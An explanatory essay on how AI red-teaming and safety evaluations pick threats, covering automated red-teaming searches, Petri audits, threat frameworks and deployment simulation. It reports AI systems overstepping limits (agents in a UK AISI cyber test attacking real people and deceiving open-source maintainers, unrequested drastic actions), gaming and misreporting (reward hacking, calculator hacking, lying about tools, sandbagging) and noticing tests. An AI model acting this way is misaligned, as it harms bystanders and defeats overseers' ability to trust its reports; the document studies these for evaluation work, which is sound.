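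In both tools, one axis of the grid, or *archive*, lists risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and the other lists styles of attack, such as role play. In each round the tool draws a stored prompt and picks a cell at random. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to suit that cell, and the model under test replies. In Rainbow Teaming, a judge model compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell, and the better prompt stays. In RainbowPlus, the judge instead estimates the probability that the reply is unsafe, and the tool keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6.

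As in fuzzing, a search that stores many results, like RainbowPlus, finds much more than one that keeps a single best entry, like Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues started each search from 150 prompts and ran it for 1,000 rounds. Against one model from Mistral, Rainbow Teaming ended with 100 distinct prompts and RainbowPlus with 10,418. Against Google's Gemma 2, in searches that started from one of the six prompt collections, the success rate was 2.84% for Rainbow Teaming and 82.63% for RainbowPlus.

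The axes, however, are a threat taxonomy. The search can move beyond its seeds by filling cells that no seed belonged to, but it cannot add a row for an unlisted risk or a third axis, such as conversation length. If the mutator wrote a prompt that exposed an unlisted failure, the archive could not record what was new about it. RainbowPlus files every successful prompt under the cell it asked the mutator to fill, and its published algorithm does not check whether the prompt belongs there. A full archive therefore shows that the tool got an unsafe reply while aiming at each cell.

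Dang and colleagues adapted the axes from the taxonomy behind Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers. A small Llama Guard model judged responses during the search, and a larger one measured the final success rates. Dang and colleagues call the larger one independent, but the grid and both judges could easily miss any harm that the shared taxonomy omits.

This is the language-model version of the one-step comparison. The judge gives partial credit for harms on its list, so the search can improve a prompt gradually. If a harm isn't on the list, the score may not rise even when the model fails completely.

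Other guided tools use feedback to divide their budget between categories. *CART* chooses its next category by Thompson sampling, which picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. It therefore returns to categories that have produced failures while still checking uncertain ones. It found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts for every model where the two could be compared. The evidence it found also depended on which models wrote the tests and judged the replies, so the choice of these models is a starting assumption too.

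Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, make coverage a formal requirement. They ran an evolutionary search on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, and found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, against 12 for human experts with the same number of queries. They define coverage as

C = (categories with at least one finding above the threshold) / 6

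and the search reached full coverage. Wei and colleagues write that this requirement prevents "systematic blind spots". It can do so only within the six categories, which include reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose) and misuse of tools. Sycophancy, the fault in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, is not one of them. A search could score 100% on this measure without ever looking for it.

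### Doing without the grid

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tried a search with no predefined cells. Their tool sorts prompts into "species" by similarity as it runs, and breeds new prompts mostly within a species so that one successful line doesn't take over the population. They ran each version of the method ten times, starting every run with the same 50 prompts and stopping after 2,000 tests.

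The versions differed in how they measured similarity. One used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The other used a model trained to predict whether one sentence implies another, and treated two prompts as similar only if each implied the other. When Shelar and Desell combined each measure with a method that links prompts through chains of near neighbours, both versions reached the same best median score. The embedding version kept successful prompts spread over the original topics, while most of the implication version's successful prompts were variations on a few of those topics.

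So removing the grid only moved the assumption about what counts as different into the similarity measure. The assumption is harder to see there than in a taxonomy, where a reader can spot a missing row, because a reader can't tell by inspection which prompts an embedding will group together. More species did not reliably bring more varied results, and the variety among the highest-scoring prompts fell during the search in every version.

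Although the search could vary how it worded its prompts, it always looked for the same kind of harm. OpenAI's moderation tool scores a reply on several kinds of harmful content, and Shelar and Desell measured success by the score for one selected category.

### Petri and its seeds

Petri, an auditing tool that began at Anthropic, replaces the fixed mutation rules with an auditor model that can plan. Working from a short written seed, the auditor plays the user, writes the system prompt for the model under test, creates imaginary tools and makes up their results. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* notes that the model under test sees only this simulated environment and has no memory of any branch of the conversation that the auditor has rolled back.

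One audit shows how much a short instruction can uncover. Anthropic used Petri to place models inside fictional companies, gave them routine jobs such as summarising documents, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report the company, and did so more readily when their instructions gave them more freedom to act. A few reported harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean. Petri made these variations easy to try. But Anthropic had already described the basic scenario in an earlier report on its Claude 4 models, and the researchers chose to vary how serious the wrongdoing was.

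The first release of Petri, in October 2025, came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic used on 14 models and called too few to explore many possible edge cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more in January, for a total of 181. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops the tool, lists over 170 in its current documentation, so the built-in library has not grown much. Users can also add their own seeds.

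AFL adds an interesting input to its queue as soon as it finds one. Petri's standard audit has no such queue and runs each seed separately, so a discovery in one conversation becomes a new seed only if somebody reads the transcript and writes one. Anthropic's advice on writing seeds describes how researchers do this. They brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues. They try rough drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and then read the transcripts and revise.

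The transcripts contain patterns that go beyond a single seed. While testing Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers noticed that Grok 4, a model from xAI, repeatedly took drastic steps nobody had asked for and misdescribed them when questioned. Petri scored unrequested action and deception separately, and people connected the two by reading the conversations.

The wording of the seeds also matters. Models can often tell that they are being tested, so Anthropic rewrote many seeds to make the scenarios more realistic and added a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together, the two changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they suspected a test by a median of 47%. But several models also took fewer unrequested actions. The rewritten scenarios had made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models apparently missed them. A lower score could therefore mean that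 a model behaves better or only that it didn't notice the opportunity. Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on the proportion of seeds that could plausibly bring out each behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary".

Three extensions each remove one of Petri's assumptions. The auditor normally invents the surroundings afresh for each run. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes repeated runs of one seed hard to compare, and proposes preparing the surroundings in advance. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* replaces the invented surroundings with the real instructions and tools of a working product, such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. In audits for reward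 hacking, this raised a measure of how well the transcripts pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. The change made no significant difference to how often the models cheated, so the invented surroundings had probably not distorted that result much.

In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a researcher describes a behaviour in a sentence or so, and a language model writes the scenarios and the scale for judging them. Nobody has to write the seeds by hand, but the researcher still has to name the behaviour. Because the scenarios and the scale come from the same description, a misunderstanding in it would affect both.

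### Systems that enlarge their own start

A more ambitious approach lets the system add to what it started with, as *AutoRedTeamer* does for attack methods. One of its two agents searches a database of academic papers for work from the past year and scores each paper on novelty and reported success. It turns the promising methods into code, and also proposes new ones by combining ideas from several papers. It tests each method on part of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Methods that succeed less than 30% of the time go back for repair, and the rest join a library. The second agent uses this library to test models and records which methods and combinations work.

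The gain was clearest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best-defended of the four models compared. *AutoRedTeamer* succeeded on 28% of HarmBench requests, compared with 14% for the best fixed set of attacks and 5% for the best competing search method. After the initial setup, it also needed fewer queries than the most thorough competing search method.

This removes the fixed list of methods, but the user still supplies the risk categories or the specific requests, and one judge model still decides what counts as harmful. The trial on HarmBench adds a further filter, because a new method that was good at exposing some harm HarmBench leaves out, but poor at everything else, would fail it. The library will therefore tend to grow towards better ways of producing harms that HarmBench already covers.

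Automated Capability Discovery, which Lu, Hu and Clune introduced in 2025, starts with no list of harms or skills. One language model, the "scientist", proposes tasks for a "subject" model, which may be a copy of the same model. The scientist writes the instructions for each task and a way to grade the answers. The subject attempts the task, and the result goes into an archive that the scientist consults before proposing another. To keep near-copies out of the archive, the method finds the stored tasks most similar to a new one and has a model judge whether the new task is interestingly different. The tasks can reveal both unexpected abilities and unexpected failures.

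This is the nearest equivalent in language-model testing to AFL's queue, since a discovery changes what the system tries next and nobody has to name the categories beforehand. But AFL measures novelty by whether the program ran new code, while here a model judges it. The scientist is limited to tasks it can generate and write down with a method of grading, and a subject trained on much the same text may share its gaps. Leaving the list open does not make the scientist more likely to come up with a harm known only to one community, like the local euphemisms in Gaikwad's argument.

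The method also doesn't rank its findings by importance. A search for interesting tasks may record that a model fails at a word puzzle and that it can plan an intrusion into a computer network, without marking the second as more urgent. Someone still has to judge which results would change a decision about releasing the model.

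## The view that tests for severe harm should start from a list of threats

Developers who test for catastrophic harm decide in advance which results would matter. They write a short list of threats, work out what a model would have to do to make each one real, and test for that. They know these tests will miss other failures. On this view, a narrow list is the right way to use a limited budget, whereas Gaikwad treats it as a fault to correct.

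Suppose an evaluator can do 1,000 test runs, and a model shows a given dangerous behaviour in 1% of the runs aimed at it. If the evaluator spreads the runs evenly over 100 possible harms, each gets ten runs, and the chance of catching a particular harm is about 10%. If the evaluator tests only the five worst, each gets 200 runs and the chance rises to about 87%. This leaves the other 95 untested, so it is better only if the five are much worse than the rest.

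Real budgets are tighter than this, because some tests need laboratory studies or weeks of expert time. Even a single capability can be too broad to test fully. Gekker and colleagues point out that software flaws differ in so many meaningful ways that a test set containing all of them would be impractical.

The case for starting with the worst harms is that they should get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing and releasing its most capable models, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the bar this high for that reason, and it handles lesser harms through its other safety work.

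Turning the results into a decision also requires a threshold. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on it while they design the test, because a dispute then does far less damage than one over the final results. A company that sets the threshold after seeing the score could also place it just above that score.

OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind to its model Astra. In April 2025 it defined a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model can reach this level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the definition, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards.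 OpenAI had written the definition more than a year earlier, so it can't have fitted the definition to Astra's results. However, Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework around the definition after Astra neared the threshold.

### How a threat gets onto OpenAI's list

OpenAI has two lists. The Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, covers four kinds of risk:

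- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

When it published the second document, OpenAI (2026) called the first one "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

A new capability can join the three tracked ones only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The risk must be *plausible*, meaning that someone can describe a causal path from the model to the harm. It must be *measurable*, with tests that closely track the potential for harm. It must be *severe*, by the definition above. It must be *net new*, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. And it must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that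 people feel the harm at once or that nothing feasible can stop it once it has begun.

Four of these criteria concern the danger itself, but whether a risk is measurable depends partly on the evaluators. A grave danger that nobody yet knows how to test for will stay off the tracked list. OpenAI keeps a waiting list, called Research Categories, for such dangers. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities there, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The list also included *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction.

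The history of persuasion on these lists shows how much their contents depend on definitions. OpenAI dropped it from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. A year later, harmful manipulation appeared in the Frontier Governance Framework, which has a much lower threshold and covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That framework exists to satisfy regulators, so the law probably explains the return.

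Listing a threat does not guarantee that it will be tested before release. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluations before it. Most of its levels for loss of control are also exploratory.

A fault like the sycophancy in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o would almost certainly not meet the Preparedness Framework's criteria for severity and speed. The framework therefore excludes such faults by choice, and a clean result under it gives no evidence about whether a model has them.

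### From a threat to a test

Evaluators continue to narrow their search after a threat is on the list, as Gekker and colleagues' example of insiders attacking critical infrastructure shows. Each choice makes the next one easier but excludes some possible failures from consideration.

| What the evaluator settles | Choice in the example | What the tests will no longer look for |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Whether to allow release, considering the next year and one jurisdiction | Attacks elsewhere, and dangers that take longer to appear |
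| The threat | Developers without security training attack infrastructure | Help for expert attackers, and attacks the model starts by itself |
| The scenario | The attackers work at the site | Attacks by outsiders, and attacks on nuclear plants if the jurisdiction has none |
| The capability | Running harmful code while moving between machines on the network | Skill at researching a target from outside |
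| The threshold | The model's code moves through the network and does damage 10% of the time | Models that succeed less often |

Most of these exclusions are sensible, since the insiders already know the site and how to program. Gekker and colleagues advise focusing on capabilities that remove a bottleneck for the attacker, handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attack grow much larger.

The threshold is harder to defend because the right figure depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, which is itself an assumption about the scenario. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would pass, but an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm, a 5% success rate may be harmless.

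The evaluator then needs a *proxy task*, a safe stand-in for the real attack. Gekker and colleagues use the example of testing whether a model can discover new software flaws to show how hard it is to build a good proxy. The evaluator gives the model flawed code and asks it to use the flaw to obtain hidden information. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may remember the answer. If the flaw wasn't in the training data but is described online, a model with internet access can look it up. Cutting off the internet solves that problem but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access.

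Scoring also discards information. If the evaluator gives credit only for complete success, a model that completes 90% of an attack and fails at the end scores zero. That may be reasonable if the worry is a model acting alone, but it is a poor measure of how much the model would help a person who could do the last part.

Finally, the evaluator has to get the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call *elicitation*. The evaluator may try different instructions, train the model further, or add *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best scaffolding available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

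In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites this case. An evaluator who relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated the model, even though they had chosen the right threat, capability and task.

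### What has to be true for a clean result to mean safety

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what an evaluator takes for granted when a model fails the tests and the developer concludes that it is safe. For a model that already exists, they name three assumptions:

1. *Complete threat modelling.* The evaluator has considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
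2. *Valid proxy tasks.* A model that fails the proxy task cannot carry out the real one.
3. *Adequate elicitation.* The evaluator has drawn out the abilities that matter for the threat.

Developers also use tests to predict whether the next, more capable model will be dangerous. They look for *precursor capabilities*, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop or add safeguards when they see them. A model will probably write basic programs before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door, for example. The three assumptions above apply again to future threats and to the tests for precursors, and Barnett and Thiergart add four more:

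- The dangerous capability really does require the precursor.
- The gap between the two is wide enough, and the tests frequent enough, for evaluators to notice the first before the second arrives.
- Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
- They can turn those measurements into accurate forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could track the inputs if developers reported them honestly. They are much more doubtful about the gap, because a single improvement in training could produce the precursor and the dangerous capability together, and then the tests would give no warning. Forecasters also had no track record in 2024 that would justify relying on them.

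Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, development would stop. They also argue that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for systems that might act on their own. Applied as written, the rule would therefore halt work on any system for which that risk was serious, whatever its test results.

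### A second route to the same harm

The second assumption can fail even when the evaluator has named the right harm and built an excellent test. Suppose an insider wants to wipe an important server at a power station. The evaluator assumes that the insider's code must spread across the network without setting off the security software, and tests whether the model can write such code. The evaluator has not considered that the model could instead help the insider deceive an administrator who already has access to the server.

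Let *a* be the chance that the model is good enough for the network route, and *b* the chance that it is good enough for the deception. If the two are independent, the chance that the model can help cause the harm by at least one route is

1 - (1 - a)(1 - b)

Suppose *a* is 20% and *b* is 30%. Before the test, the chance is 44%. The model then fails the network task, and the test is good enough to rule out the network route completely. The chance falls to 30%, which is *b*. The evaluator, who knows only about the network route, thinks it has fallen from 20% to zero.

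Running the network test a thousand more times would leave the 30% where it is. And if the network route was never likely to work, the test tells the evaluator almost nothing. With *a* at 1%, a failed test lowers the true chance only from 30.7% to 30%. (If the skills tend to go together, failure at one is some evidence against the other, but a model can easily be weak at network attacks and good at writing persuasive messages.)

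The thieves in Anderson's survey exploited this kind of gap when they copied account numbers from receipts instead of breaking the banks' encryption.

Gekker and colleagues recommend that evaluators check for unexpected shortcuts by mapping out every kind of output that would pass the test and making sure none is easier to produce than the intended one. They cite a model that had to make its output match a certain file. It deleted the file, produced an empty output and got a nearly perfect score. Their check would find shortcuts like this, but not another way to wipe the server, since the test does not include one.

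### Why human attackers are the easier case

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle justify all three assumptions about existing models for misuse by people. The list of threats only needs to include routes to harm that a malicious person could find and use, and evaluators can consult experts who know how such people work. Evaluators can also give themselves an advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training, or by training it further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If skilled evaluators with these advantages can't get dangerous help from the model, an amateur probably can't either.

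This reasoning holds only while evaluators keep their advantage over attackers. If someone steals the model's *weights* (the numbers that define it), or the developer publishes them, attackers can train the model too. A government's hackers might also be better than the evaluators, who have little way of knowing how good those hackers are. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations were missing important threats or underestimating what models could do, even for misuse.

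When a model acts on its own, evaluators have to anticipate how the model might attack instead of how a human might. The model may find a route that no person would, especially if its training covers material that few people could combine. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that experts miss. A model may also carry out an attack without needing the skill that the proxy task tests.

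Elicitation is also harder for autonomous action than for misuse. Evaluators testing for misuse need to find only what other people could get out of the model, but for autonomous action they need to find the most the model can do, and it might deliberately do badly. Further training can sometimes bring out a hidden skill, but it requires examples, and nobody has examples of an attack that nobody has thought of. A model that acts against its developer could also do damage before release, during training or internal use, whereas a developer that discovers a misuse risk after training can still decide not to release the model.

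The distinction is useful, though Barnett and Thiergart draw it a little too sharply. A model acting alone still needs access, time and some way to affect the world, and developers can limit all of these. An evaluator can therefore rule out some routes to harm by examining the system around the model, without knowing everything the model can do. OpenAI lists such arguments among its possible safeguards, for example showing that the model has no channel for causing the harm. These arguments replace an assumption about the model's abilities with one about the system's security, which engineers can at least inspect.

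### What an incomplete list can support

Supporters of threat lists don't have to claim that their lists are complete. Gekker and colleagues say that defining every threat beforehand is often unfeasible, and recommend starting with the main ones and refining the list as the work goes on. A test that finds a dangerous capability is informative even if the list omits others. OpenAI could act on Astra's cybersecurity results without knowing whether it had overlooked another danger.

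A negative result can support only the claim that a particular model, tested with a stated amount of effort, did not reach a stated threshold on tasks that represent a stated threat. That is enough to inform a decision about that threat, but not to call the model safe. Each qualification matters. For example, GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% when more effort went into testing it.

Barnett and Thiergart accept most of this. They would keep running evaluations even where nobody can justify the assumptions, because the results give policymakers shared evidence and can show the latest point by which someone must act. They object when a developer uses a clean result as proof of safety.

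OpenAI's practice falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, if a model stays below the preset marks on the automated tests, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. But OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This caution partly makes up for weak elicitation, but not for a threat missing from the list, because nobody will ask whether the tests have ruled that threat out.

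### The cyber test of July 2026

A failure can turn up in a test designed to measure something else, as happened in an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared an existing *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. In 122 runs, seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes as retrieving a protected piece of data from the simulated network.

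AISI prioritised elicitation. It gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

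AISI discovered this through its general security monitoring, not through the test's own measurements. On the morning of July 28, the monitoring flagged data leaving one of AISI's systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and shut down all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

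The test conditions gave this failure a real chance of occurring, but a score for solving the challenge could not reveal it. A more cautious test, with no internet access, would have kept the agents away from real people but also hidden the tendency. Finding the tendency doesn't justify putting real people at risk, but an evaluator who closes off the outside world needs to simulate it convincingly to find the same fault.

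The agents had also found a second route. AISI had given them internet access to download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to target people. In some runs, AISI had set up the instructions wrongly, so the agent believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This error probably encouraged agents to target people but doesn't fully explain why they did, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed.

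The incident supports Barnett and Thiergart's worry about autonomous systems, but not their more exotic version of it, because people have long deceived software maintainers. OpenAI had mentioned social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access or help, when it put long-range autonomy on its waiting list in 2025. The general threat was therefore already on at least one developer's list. AISI was testing for a different threat in its exercise, and says it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

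AISI's follow-up work shows that evaluators who added the threat to a list would still have to decide how to judge it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated.

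Evaluators may also have older cases in their records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cyber evaluation in January 2026. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained this one, and the company did not find the incident until August.

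## The view that tests should start from recorded use

Red-teamers, search tools and lists of threats all depend on a person or model to come up with the situations in which a system might fail. A company whose earlier models have many users can also draw on its records of what those users asked. On this view, evaluators should give the new model a random sample of real requests and see what it does, so that nobody has to guess which subjects matter. Requests for advice, which the red-teamers in Weidinger and colleagues' comparison barely touched, would turn up in the sample about as often as users make them.

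OpenAI calls its version *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for preferring it to hand-built tests for predicting how a model will behave in ordinary use. Hand-built tests may cover too few situations. Their designers often pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate on those prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. And models sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

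### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to release model X while the public is still using model Y. The procedure has five steps:

1. *Sample.* Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. *Replay.* Have X write the next reply.
3. *Audit.* Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
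4. *Freeze.* Add any new kinds to the list, fix a way of measuring each one (here, written instructions for a grading model), and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast for X.
5. *Check.* After release, apply the same measures to real conversations with X. Find out whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

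Because the retained text can include many earlier exchanges, this method can find some failures that appear only late in a conversation. But X writes only one reply, and Y wrote all the earlier ones, so the replay won't show whether X would have gradually led a user toward harm over ten exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several exchanges in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

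They argue that the method largely reduces coverage to the problems of simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. These correspond to the two factors in p = t × r. If the replay is faithful and users' requests don't change, the chance *t* that a test triggers a failure equals the failure's rate in ordinary use, and the evaluator can make up for a low rate by running more tests. The chance *r* of recognising the failure still depends on the audit and the grading model.

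### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background.

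The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. The model was in use by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Their headline result is that, where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). This is a small sample, pooled over three releases. Three of the five cases that separate the two methods are about extremism. Every model had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts in that category, so that test could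 not predict a change in either direction. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have had a forecast of 15 or about 7. Individual forecasts varied a lot, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

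| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a much cheaper forecast, which is that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. The results gave no support for this. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues used a standard penalty for forecasts of rare events. If *K* out of *N* sampled replies show the misbehaviour, a forecast rate *q* receives

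penalty = -[K log q + (N - K) log(1 - q)] / N

The more probable a forecast made the observed count, the smaller its penalty. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation had a slightly larger penalty than the no-change forecast, although it did better in 11 of them. A few common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average. The simulation did much better than the no-change forecast on lying about tools, because it predicted that this would triple, but it did worse by about as much on fabricated facts and was also worse on calculator hacking.

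Williams and colleagues report that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be. The simulation had the smaller error in only three of the nine steadier categories. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most when it decides whether to release a model. But it concedes that occasional large errors make a predicted jump harder to trust, since the jump could be an artefact of the simulation.

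The simulation's rate forecasts were better than those from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, and the overall difference was just significant. However, the team found and fixed an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, and says the result should not count as confirmatory. It also corrected a mistyped figure that had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

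Only the fifth step can expose errors like these, and a developer can easily lose the chance to carry it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a July release, says the company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. For the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and decided that this did not materially change the model's overall risk. The simulation had probably improved by then. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of disallowed content differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2.

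### Calculator hacking

The best evidence that recorded use can reveal a failure nobody had anticipated comes from GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this *calculator hacking* as a form of reward hacking.

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, but the older GPT-5 conversations already contained the kinds of request that triggered it. Williams and colleagues later replayed those conversations with GPT-5.1, ran the automated audit, and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before the release. An evaluator would not have needed a hypothesis about browsers or arithmetic.

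In a retrospective trial, the audit found calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment that the team knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is. Calculator hacking was also common, with the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. The team concluded that no new type occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects any new type that appears at least ten times.

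Calculator hacking was hard to forecast even though it was already known. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had nearly gone away since GPT-5.2, when it had more than tripled.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates beyond chance had to come from the simulated environment. The environment was the main source of most of the largest errors, including this one. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was the software it used to generate replies, which differed from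 the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this.

### Making the replay realistic

Models are less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests than invented scenarios such as Petri's, which Anthropic had to rewrite because models kept getting suspicious. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional evaluations. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

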